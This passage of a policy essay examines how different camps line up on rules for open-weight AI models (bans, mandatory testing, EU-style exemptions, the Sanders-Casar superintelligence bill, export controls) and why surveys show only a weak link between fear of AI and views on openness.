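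In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez argue that open models weaker than the leading closed ones would avoid the safety problem but would not spread power. A competitive open model would change that, but they doubt that a government already restricting closed models of that strength would let anyone publish one. They want permanent public-interest institutions that provide a level of access between secrecy and full release. Trusted researchers could study the inner workings of a company's model through a secure system, and the company could not choose the researchers or cut them off because it disliked their questions.

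Asawa and Gonzalez's proposal addresses the main defect of staged access, which is that the developer usually chooses the few approved users who get a model first. They compare their idea to medicine, where a company develops a drug but regulators and outside scientists help to judge it. They concede that the frontier laboratories set out to do much the same work as the institutions they propose, but came to need so much money that they had to bring in investors. To avoid this, they want government, industry and philanthropists to guarantee the institutions' funding permanently. That would protect the institutions from investors, but less from their funders, who would probably include AI companies.

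Public computing would reduce that dependence. Chatham House argued in 2024 that public research institutions and supercomputing centres were among the few bodies able to compete with the AI giants on funding and equipment. It pointed to a French plan for open models and an American pilot scheme to provide researchers with computing power and data. The gap between public and private spending has since become very large. Zhang and colleagues cite forecasts that the four biggest American cloud companies would spend more than $500 billion on capital investment in 2026, most of it on hardware. A $5 billion public programme would be about a hundredth of that. Switzerland's Apertus shows that public institutions can produce a fully open model, though one well behind the frontier. A public supercomputer is worth having even if it never produces the best model, because universities can use it to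 check companies' claims or train models that no company would find profitable.

These measures would reveal a secret model only if outsiders also knew what the leading companies were doing. Bostrom thought it generally good for developers to be open about their goals and how they are governed, and clearly good for them to share safety methods if that did not give away too much else. He was less sure about openness about capabilities, which would help society prepare but would also help a government see when to take over a leading laboratory. Someone who fears a coup by a company might welcome the government having this information, but someone who fears a coup by a president would want the legislature, the courts and other independent bodies to get it at the same time.

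## How do the camps line up when a specific rule is proposed?

Few of the rules legislators have proposed are simply for or against open weights. Some would stop people from publishing or using particular models. Others would require developers to test their strongest models however they release them, exempt open models from duties that apply to closed ones, or halt frontier development for everyone. People who agree about openness in general often disagree about these rules.

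### Banning release or use

A ban can apply to publishing a model or to using one. Hendrycks and colleagues want to ban publishing models that are as good at virology as an expert. Bans on use have mostly targeted China. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban importing any AI technology developed there, which would presumably have covered downloaded files. In July 2026 officials considered stopping American companies from using Chinese open models.

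In *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and Meyers ask what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answers depend largely on whom the government wants to stop. A bank would obey a ban on using Kimi K3, because it has auditors and could lose its licence, but a ransomware gang would not. Such a ban could make American companies less dependent on China but, as Amodei pointed out, it would do nothing about misuse. A ban on publishing weights could reduce misuse, because it would apply before the gang had them, but it would bind only developers within the government's reach.

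Adding a Chinese developer to the Entity List does less than either. The list restricts what American companies may sell to the developer, but it doesn't stop them from downloading the files the developer publishes. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans can still download its model GLM-5.3.

An American ban on publishing model weights might also conflict with the Constitution, because courts are very reluctant to let the government block publication in advance. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system. For other kinds of licensing, courts have insisted on short deadlines and quick review by a judge. A regulator might struggle to meet those deadlines when assessing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

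In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) argue against restriction in general from the history of software. Open source let students learn from working programs without paying large corporations. It let Facebook's founders build their first site with free tools, and it produced Linux when Microsoft's Windows might have had a monopoly. Lambert and Xu think openness has the same benefits in AI. They see Anthropic and OpenAI becoming a duopoly and open-weight models as the only alternative for start-ups and universities. They expect that if the United States restricted open models because so many are Chinese, other countries would adopt the Chinese ones anyway. They want more support for American open models instead.

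This is a good argument against banning the whole category. It is much weaker against a ban on a few dangerous models, since students and start-ups can do nearly everything Lambert and Xu describe with a model that knows no virology. They also argue that openness makes models safer, because more engineers can fix bugs in the software that runs them and tune out unwanted behaviour such as censorship. But tuning can also remove refusals. Lambert and Xu concede that open models near the frontier may need monitoring. Two months after they wrote, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Lambert judged comparable to Mythos.

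Other opponents stress side effects. An article from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, warns that a ban on Chinese models would invite retaliation, and compares the ban to American tariffs that keep out Chinese electric cars and raise prices. The version of the industry letter that Microsoft (2026) posted in August admits that modified copies of a model are hard to trace or reverse, but still rejects prohibition.

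Hardly anyone who fears an AI catastrophe has asked for a ban on all open weights. Anthropic says it does not support one, and Bourgon wants developers to open every model that is safe to open. Lambert and Xu also worry that a law might restrict open models inadvertently, which seems more likely than a deliberate ban.

### Testing every sufficiently capable model

California came close to such a law in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied to both open and closed models if their training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. Llama 3.1, the largest well-known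 open model at the time, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so the bill would not have covered it.

Supporters of open models fought the bill anyway, because they expected later models to cross the line. They objected that nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers, and Wiener amended the bill to limit the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. They also objected to how the bill treated fine-tuning. Someone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model could become responsible for the result, but below that amount the original developer remained responsible. Meta could therefore have been responsible for a version of its model that a stranger had fine-tuned for $50,000. No amendment could easily settle this objection, because cheap fine-tuning is one of the main ways a published model becomes dangerous.

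Meta, Google, OpenAI, a16z and LeCun all opposed SB 1047. OpenAI had not published a language model's weights since GPT-2, so it can hardly have been defending its own open releases. Musk and the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm was a sponsor, supported the bill. After it was amended, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one. Just Security cites the backlash against the bill as an example of why the Biden administration left open models out of its export controls a few months later.

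Hawley's import bill singled out China, but the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, treats every developer alike. It would make developers of the largest models take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them. The text on Congress.wiki defines deployment as giving anyone outside the developer's custody access to a system, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, developers would have to hand over their code, training data and weights if asked, and would pay at least $1 million for each day of a violation. Handing over weights should trouble open developers less than closed ones, since open developers are about to publish them anyway. The same may not be true of training data, which most open-weight developers keep secret.

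The burden is heavier when a model has to pass the test. Suppose a regulator allows a product to answer no more than one dangerous request in a thousand. A company has a model that refuses 95 per cent of them, and a separate filter that catches 99 per cent of the answers that get through. About one request in 2,000 succeeds, so the product passes. A second company wants to publish an identical model. Users won't have to run the filter, so one request in twenty succeeds, which is fifty times the limit, and nearly all requests might succeed if users fine-tune the model.

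The regulator could instead test both models with every safeguard removed. Both companies would then get the same result, but the rule would stop the first from selling a product that its filter makes reasonably safe. So a regulator has to choose between testing the model and testing the product, and testing the product favours closed developers.

A careful regulator would also demand a wider margin of safety from the open developer, which can't withdraw its model if the test misses something. Cost matters too, since a $5 million test is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but a quarter of the budget of a university group that has $20 million to train a model.

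Defenders of testing reply that the rule depends on how dangerous a model is. They say an open developer faces a harder test because its model is harder to control, while a developer of weaker models faces no test. After Amodei's statement, the law firm Mishcon de Reya considered this reply in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). The firm calls a capability threshold with an exemption for smaller developers "the right structure", but says a rich laboratory can bear it more easily than a small open-source team. It also argues that such a threshold is easier to justify in law than a rule about openness, because regulators generally care about foreseeable harm rather than licences.

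The reply justifies the part of the burden that comes from danger, but not the rest, such as charging a university the same fee as Google or using a test that a competitor helped design. Mishcon de Reya thinks AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 might help with both problems. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists separate definitions for a "frontier developer" and a "large frontier developer", and for independent organisations that would verify what developers do.

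A testing law also has to set either a fixed limit on danger or a limit on marginal risk, and Amodei's statement doesn't specify which. A fixed limit would block a new open model that adds no danger beyond that of models people can already download, while a marginal limit would loosen with every release, even those from countries that do no testing.

### Exempting open models

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. A developer does not have to write either kind if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

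The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which the law presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models, whether open or closed, must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A neutral rule can still be harder for open developers to follow. For example, they must report serious incidents but may never hear of one that happens on somebody else's computer.

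DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fall below the EU's training-compute threshold and so face lighter rules, but MIRI's draft treaty would have forbidden anyone to train them. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, a hundred times the treaty's limit, and one of the conditions in China's draft export controls uses the same figure. Newsom's objection to SB 1047's threshold applies to all of these, and better training methods will let more capable models stay below them.

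The EU exemption also requires a properly open licence. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or makes large users negotiate separate terms. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open would probably fail that condition even if they had used very little computing, but Apertus should qualify.

The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered "certain closed-weight AI model exports", as the law firm WilmerHale put it, but exempted published weights, however powerful the model. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send a model to one data centre abroad, but not to post the same model publicly online. That looks perverse, though the rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, and there is little point in restricting a model when people can download its equal. The Trump administration dropped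 the rule in May 2025. That August, Kratsios suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025), and contrasted this with talk in Washington a year earlier of a ban.

Europe's version suits people who want small and medium-sized models to be free and the strongest ones to face tests. Amodei would also spare weaker models, but both open and closed ones. Accelerationists need an exemption less because they would rather not have the underlying duties. Governments have not agreed on any of these designs. *Beyond the Binary* compared the EU, the United States, China and Britain and found no common standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

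### Halting frontier development

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or can destroy or disempower humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before public deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

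The bill also covers some weaker systems. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), which is hostile to the bill, quotes the list, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call reports that the characteristics also include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions.

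The ban on possession matters most for open weights. Only the developer and hosts of a closed model have copies of it, but if GLM-5.3 turned out to have a listed characteristic, everyone who had downloaded it, including a hospital that uses it to scan software for flaws, would possess a banned system. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system, which it could do in a company's data centre but hardly on thousands of private computers.

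The version of the bill that the sponsors summarized three weeks earlier would have restricted openness even more. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that "can easily be modified" to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The developer of a published model would have had to keep its abilities far enough below that level to allow for whatever others might add by fine-tuning it.

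Some people inside the AI companies support the bill. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz thinks the present course will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe". Sen. Bernie Sanders also argues in a press release that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future. LeCun and Zuckerberg object to concentrated control too, but they want many people to have advanced AI, whereas Sanders wants nobody to build the most powerful kind.

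Some people who worry about AI still did not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for something "more measured". The scientist Gary Marcus wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement only, which he thought some Republicans might support. That would be close to what danielms wants, and it might not affect today's open models if Congress defined recursive self-improvement narrowly.

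### Getting other countries to agree

In June 2026 the United States acted alone in trying to restrict two models. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that the company needed a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as something any enterprise could download and run.

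The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the controls were hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. GLM-5.2 was some months behind, so "comparable" is somewhat too strong, but customers who had just lost access to Fable could still find it useful.

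One country outside an agreement can do much more damage to it by publishing a model than by selling access to one. A closed company has a limited number of chips and can refuse customers, whereas anyone can use published weights, including people in the countries that kept to the agreement. Suppose ten countries each have a developer able to build a dangerous model, and each country has a 95 per cent chance of preventing its publication. If these chances are independent, the probability that nobody publishes is only 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. An agreement also has to work before publication, because later penalties cannot undo the release.

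Khawam concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Mishcon de Reya thinks chips are the only realistic one, because they are scarce and physically traceable, while software costs almost nothing to copy. That may be too pessimistic, since governments can also require a licence before a developer publishes a model, as China's draft would, and regulate the cloud companies that host the largest models. Controls on hosts would keep a banned model away from most ordinary businesses. They would do less to stop a criminal group or a foreign army with its own computers, and nothing to stop people running small models on laptops.

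If the United States stopped only its own developers from releasing open models, China's would still be available. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China. This is a strong objection to a US-only rule for anyone worried about Chinese influence, but for someone worried about a pandemic, its strength depends on which country's developer would be first to publish a dangerous model.

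Amodei hopes China would join global tests because China is also vulnerable to a pandemic, and biology is probably the best place to start. Some Chinese scholars already want to keep dangerous models closed, and China could keep such a model as long as it didn't publish it. Hacking is a less promising place to start, because governments hack one another and may welcome some of the disorder that hacking causes their rivals.

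The Biological Weapons Convention, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as their template, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while running a huge secret weapons programme. A promise not to publish models would be easier to check, because anyone can see a release. But by then it is too late to prevent the harm, so the threat of punishment would have to deter governments. A promise to test every model would be harder to verify, since a country could skip the tests on a model it kept for its army, which is the kind Amodei fears most.

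International politics has mostly been moving towards openness. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. According to the Atlantic Council, Xi welcomed it the next day in the same speech in which he promoted open-source AI. Analysts at theCUBE Research report that the United States signed an international statement in China endorsing open models while officials in Washington were still debating whether to blacklist Chinese ones. An American negotiator who wanted limits on dangerous releases would have to explain how they fit with that statement.

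### Where the alliances hold and break

The broadest alliance opposes a ban on open weights as a category. Amodei, LeCun, a16z and Nvidia can all join it, and Alexander would not campaign for the ban. They split over testing, because Amodei wants it to be mandatory and several of the others fought SB 1047. An exemption for weaker open models would reunite many of them, since even MIRI accepts the publication of models that carry no great risk. On a worldwide halt, Buterin and Alexander side with MIRI, which puts Buterin at odds with most of the companies that, like him, favor open weights. In the table, "probably" marks an inference from a person's or group's stated reasons.

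| | Ban on open weights | Tests for all highly capable models | Exemption for open models | Halt to frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRI** | For dangerous models only | Probably for, but not enough | Probably for, if the models are weak | For, worldwide |
| **Amodei** | Against, as a category | For, worldwide | For weaker models, open or closed | Not among his July 2026 proposals |
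| **Alexander** | Would not campaign for one now | Probably for | No clear position | For, worldwide |
| **Buterin** | Probably against | No clear position | Probably for | Probably for, if everyone joins |
| **LeCun** | Against | Opposed SB 1047 | Probably for | Probably against |
| **a16z** | Against | Opposed SB 1047 | Probably for, if there must be rules | Probably against |
| **Signatories of the industry letter** | Against | Divided: Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Musk, who runs SpaceX, backed it | Probably for | No joint position |

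## How weak is the link between fear of AI and views on openness, and why?

Several surveys have asked the same people about AI risk and about openness, but the published results do not show whether the people most afraid of AI are the ones who oppose open models. The idea that the link is weak rests mostly on public statements by well-known people and organisations. LeCun and Amodei disagree about how dangerous AI is, yet both oppose a ban on open weights. Buterin and MIRI both fear catastrophe but disagree about publishing powerful models. These cases show that each combination of views exists, but not how common any of them is.

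### What researchers have told surveys

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers, most of whom agreed that "Advanced AI models should be open-source" (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team deliberately left "open-source" undefined, so some researchers may have thought it meant releasing a model with all its training data, and others that it meant releasing only the weights.

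The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered in their own words. Malicious use was the main worry of 10.6 per cent, concentration of power of 3.9 per cent and existential risk of 3.4 per cent. The last figure does not show how many researchers fear a catastrophe, because the question asked for only one worry, and someone who wrote "misinformation" may also fear extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* also reports that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Adding that group and the smaller ones who mentioned superintelligence, disempowerment or safety in general brings the total to at most 12 per cent.

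O'Donovan and colleagues did not compare people's worries with their views on openness, though their data could support a rough comparison. About 126 people named existential risk. If half of them favoured open models, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, so the comparison could reveal only a large difference between them and everyone else.

One published comparison shows why it is risky to guess how fear of AI relates to views on openness. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable were more likely than those who did not to worry about existential risk or alignment (5 per cent against 1 per cent). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, though these were not necessarily the same people. The sample also has limits. Only 7.6 per cent of those invited responded, and 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities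 or research organisations, where many people need open models for their work.

Fear of AI does seem to predict views on how fast to develop it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, none of which concerned openness. One was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think the risks overstated and to want advanced AI soon, while people who saw it as an uncontrollable agent were more cautious.

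The clusters were also fairly loose. In Field's results, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still worth some attention, but the overlap shows that we may learn little about someone's views from a single answer.

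An earlier survey did include open release. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices those companies could adopt. One was "no unsafe open-sourcing". Forty-three experts agreed with it, seven disagreed and one was neutral. Support was strong, but the rate of disagreement (13.7 per cent) was about three times the average for the 50 practices.

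The researchers did not ask how dangerous the experts thought AI was. They chose people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so most probably took the danger seriously. If so, a few people in a mostly worried group rejected even a rule against unsafe releases, though a large majority accepted it.

The closest thing to a measured link comes from a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). Of these researchers, 68 per cent wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. Those who gave safety a higher priority were more likely to support pre-publication review, in which a research institution seriously discusses the ethical implications of work before publishing it. Concern about safety therefore went with caution about publishing, though "safety" here included ordinary robustness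 as well as catastrophe.

Researchers can want potentially harmful work reviewed and still favour openness. Most of these researchers supported sharing every aspect of research, and 59 per cent also supported review when work might do harm. However, while 84 per cent thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22 per cent thought they must always share the trained model.

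For *How Experts in China and the United Kingdom View AI Risks*, Xu and Castro (2024) asked the same people about AI risk and open models, but they interviewed only 24 experts. All 24 thought open models offered significant benefits, including the three who named existential risk as their top worry. This is just mild evidence against a strong link between fear of AI and views on openness, because Hendrycks and colleagues also see benefits in open models and still want to ban the release of some.

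### What the public has told pollsters

In September 2023 YouGov polled 1,118 American voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that advocates limits on AI. AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 71 per cent thought the potential risks of AI outweighed its benefits, while 47 per cent opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23 per cent supported it.

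Both answers lean towards caution, but the totals are consistent with either a strong link between them or none. If everyone who opposed open-sourcing powerful models was also among the voters who thought AI more risky than beneficial, then 66 per cent of that cautious group opposed it and none of the other voters did. If instead all the less cautious voters opposed it, only about 25 per cent of the cautious group did. Either way, at least a third of the cautious group did not oppose open-sourcing.

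The question and the sample can greatly affect a poll's result. Seven weeks later, Angert (2023), in *Research*, announced that 75 per cent of business professionals wanted large language models to be open. The survey was for OpenUK, which represents Britain's open-technology sector. Business people may be keener on openness than voters, but the two organisations also asked about different things, and each got an answer that suited its cause. AIPI asked about "powerful" models and left out the word "weights" because few voters would know it, while OpenUK asked whether open models were important for transparency and fair competition.

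More recent polls have measured fear without measuring views on openness. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed about 1,300 American adults in the spring and again in the summer. The questions covered regulation, data centres, jobs and the effects of AI on thirteen areas of life, but not open models. In the summer, 68 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Those respondents might want limits on open weights, tests for closed models, or help for people who lose their jobs.

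The Annenberg Public Policy Center's results also show why a poll might miss a link that exists. A correlation ranges from −1 (two things always move in opposite directions) through 0 (no link) to +1 (they always move together). Answers about AI's overall impact on the country had a correlation of only 0.64 between the two waves, which were four months apart, so many people changed their answers. If answers about openness were just as unstable, and all the change was noise, a true correlation of −0.5 between fear and support for openness would appear in the poll as −0.32.

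### Two fears that pull in opposite directions

Fear of AI can mean several things. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. Depending on what people fear, they may have a reason to oppose open weights or to want them.

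A simple model shows what can happen when someone adds these fears together. Let *M* be a person's fear of misuse and of copies that nobody can control, and *C* their fear of concentrated power. Each has a variance (a measure of how much people differ) of 1, and their correlation is 0.3, which assumes that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others. Overall fear is *F* = *M* + *C*, and support for openness is *S* = 0.8*C* − *M*.

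The variance of *F* is then 1 + 1 + 2(0.3) = 2.6, and the variance of *S* is 0.64 + 1 − 2(0.8)(0.3) = 1.16. To get a correlation, one divides the covariance of two quantities by the square root of the product of their variances:

- For fear of misuse, the covariance with support is 0.8(0.3) − 1 = −0.76, so the correlation is −0.76/√1.16, or about −0.71.
- For fear of concentrated power, it is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the correlation is 0.5/√1.16, or about +0.46.
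- For overall fear, it is −0.76 + 0.5 = −0.26, so the correlation is −0.26/√(2.6 × 1.16), or about −0.15.

Overall fear accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in support (the square of 0.15), even though the two fears together determine support completely. One person might score 2 for fear of misuse and 0 for fear of concentrated power, and another the reverse. A pollster who asked only how afraid they were of AI would record an overall fear of 2 for both, but their support for openness is −2 for the first and +1.6 for the second.

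These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the two fears this way. The table shows how the correlations with support for openness change under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Fear of misuse | Fear of concentrated power | Overall fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | −0.71 | +0.46 | −0.15 |
| Both fears have equal weight | −0.59 | +0.59 | 0 |
| Other influences matter as much as both fears together | −0.50 | +0.33 | −0.11 |
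| Half of people think open weights do nothing to spread power | −0.85 | +0.10 | −0.47 |

The last row shows the model's main weakness. Fear of concentrated power is a reason to support open weights only for people who think open weights reduce that concentration. Open weights do very little to spread power over the development of AI. If many people came to believe this, those who fear AI would oppose openness more consistently, and the link between fear of AI and views on openness would no longer be weak.

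If the model is right, people who fear AI should talk mainly about power if they defend open weights and about misuse if they want limits. Buterin fits this prediction well. Hendrycks and colleagues fit it less well because they also fear a monopoly. Greenblatt's reasons have more to do with safety research, and Alexander's with timing, so the model does not properly explain either position.

It also leaves out the fear of an accident inside a frontier company, which worries antirez most. That fear adds to a person's overall fear of AI but gives little reason to publish or withhold weights. If it varied as much as the other two fears and was unrelated to them, the correlation between overall fear and views on openness would weaken from −0.15 to about −0.13.

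At least some people who fear a catastrophe also worry about concentrated power, as the model requires. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* noted that several widely read memos at the leaders' meeting had promoted "AI enabled human takeovers" as a risk to prioritise. Some participants answered the survey after reading them. An organiser doubted that the memos had influenced people as much as the commenter implied, but the subject was still prominent among people who had met to discuss existential risk.

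### Openness up to a point

Many people support publishing weak models and oppose publishing very dangerous ones. Even *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* says that open-sourcing has brought large net benefits for most software and AI so far. Petropoulos and colleagues want stricter conditions as models advance, and suggest that some future weights might go only to verified users. Someone with either view could honestly answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether AI should be open.

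Suppose people who are frightened of AI would allow developers to publish any model up to level 6 on some scale of dangerous ability, and people who are relaxed about it would allow any model up to level 9. If a pollster asks about a level 5 model, everybody approves and fear appears to make no difference. If the pollster asks about a level 8 model, all the relaxed people approve and all the frightened people object. If the pollster just says "open models", the answers depend on how dangerous a model each person imagines.

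If this explanation is right, people should agree more when a question states a condition, and the 84 per cent support for "no unsafe open-sourcing" fits that prediction. Schuett and colleagues suspected that support would have been even higher if the statements about release had been less general, because the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances. Other polls about AI have had the same problem. A commenter on *Community polls on alignment controversies II* complained that his answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on the definitions, and another participant had to revise an answer after learning what the pollsters meant.

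Thresholds can therefore hide a link between fear and openness. But they do not explain why equally frightened people set them at different levels. Greenblatt fears a takeover, for example, but he is much more willing than Hendrycks and colleagues to accept the release of a model that could help an amateur make a bioweapon. A more precise question would reveal that disagreement.

People also disagree about how much harm a particular model will do, as Anthropic and Lambert did over GLM-5.3. So even if people agreed on a principle, such as the safety-based tiers in *Beyond the Binary*, they would still argue about the evidence.

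### Money and national advantage

If interests drive views on openness, organisations should favour whatever helps them sell their products, and change their minds when their business changes. Chip makers, cloud companies and Chinese developers mostly fit this pattern, and governments tend to favour open models from their own country. The American Action Forum, a think tank that sees value in both open and closed models, says American businesses' growing use of Chinese models is raising questions about America's lead and its security. An organisation can hold any of these positions without having a view on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

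Commercial interests also make public statements about risk harder to interpret. In the letter that Nvidia published, the signatories wrote that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security" and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Those claims may be true, and the signatories may believe them. But a company that profits when models are cheap would have reason to make them even if it had never thought about safety.

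OpenAI and Google do not fit this explanation, because they signed the letter despite selling closed models. Meta's policy changes are harder to interpret, because it could cite both safety and business reasons for them.

Evidence from individuals is stronger evidence against the idea that views on openness depend on the sector people work in. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between university and industry researchers in their views on which parts of their work people should share. Schuett and colleagues found no significant difference between sectors on any single practice, including open-sourcing, though their sample was so small that they could have missed one.

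The UCL survey offers a similar test, because AI companies would save a lot of money and trouble if they could train on any public text or image. Yet 43 per cent of industry researchers told O'Donovan and colleagues that companies should need the creator's explicit permission, compared with 47 per cent of those in academic roles. Employees evidently do not just adopt the view that suits their employer. Interests probably explain what companies and governments do much better than they explain what researchers or voters think.

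### Who should hold the dangerous models?

Keeping a dangerous model closed leaves a company or government in control of it. A person who fears AI may accept this if they trust whoever is in control, while an equally fearful person who does not may prefer that everyone have the model. If trust explains the weak link between fear and views on openness, people with the same level of fear should disagree about openness according to whom they trust.

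Differences in trust may help explain why people who fear AI disagree about openness. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how far they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a great deal), and compared the answers with an earlier survey of the American public. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the public gave it 1.56. The United Nations scored 1.74 among researchers and 1.06 among the public. A researcher who fears AI might therefore find military control of a dangerous model more alarming than its publication, even though a voter with the same fear might be happy for the army to guard it.

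Researchers in that survey trusted Facebook least of the American companies. The company, renamed Meta, later became the best-known American publisher of open weights. Someone can consistently distrust a company and welcome its open models, because people can run those models without relying on the company.

People who trust the motives of cautious AI companies have less reason to want alternatives to them, and AIPI's 2023 poll of American voters is consistent with this. In that poll, 68 per cent thought companies advocating strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public, while 31 per cent thought they were acting from self-interest. Voters opposed open-sourcing by two to one. In the UCL survey, a majority of researchers thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, and most wanted advanced models to be open. Neither set of published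 results shows whether the same people gave both answers.

But distrust of AI companies does not always lead to support for openness. MIRI and Sanders both distrust the companies, and would stop them from building the most powerful models. Someone may also distrust the company that made a model, but distrust the strangers who would download it even more.

Trust overlaps with the fear of concentrated power, since someone who distrusts the AI companies will usually be more afraid of what they might do with that power. But unlike the two-fears model, trust can explain why someone who distrusts the government might oppose a licensing law while still wishing that a particular company would keep its model private. To separate the explanations, a pollster would have to ask about trust in companies, governments and other users, then check whether any of these predicted views on openness among people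 with the same fears.

### Tactical silence

Perhaps many people who fear AI privately oppose open weights but think it unwise to raise the subject. Greenblatt and Alexander both gave political reasons not to campaign against them. If others agree, the link between fear and opposition should be stronger in anonymous surveys than in public statements.

The anonymous experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues overwhelmingly opposed unsafe open-sourcing, whereas most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral in public. This is the pattern we would see if the organisations opposed it privately but kept quiet. But the experts answered three years earlier, and agreeing with a statement takes much less effort than campaigning, so someone could support a policy and still prioritise other work.

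Greenblatt and Alexander are also poor examples of silence, since both have published their views at length. Silence cannot explain why someone like Buterin defends open-weight laboratories, when he could have said nothing. It may explain why so few safety organisations fight open weights, but it does much less to explain why some people who fear AI support them.

People on the other side may also keep quiet. An employee of a closed AI company who wants its models published has an obvious reason not to say so in public. If people who fear AI stay silent on both sides of the openness debate, public statements could make the link look weaker or stronger than it is.

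### What famous examples leave out

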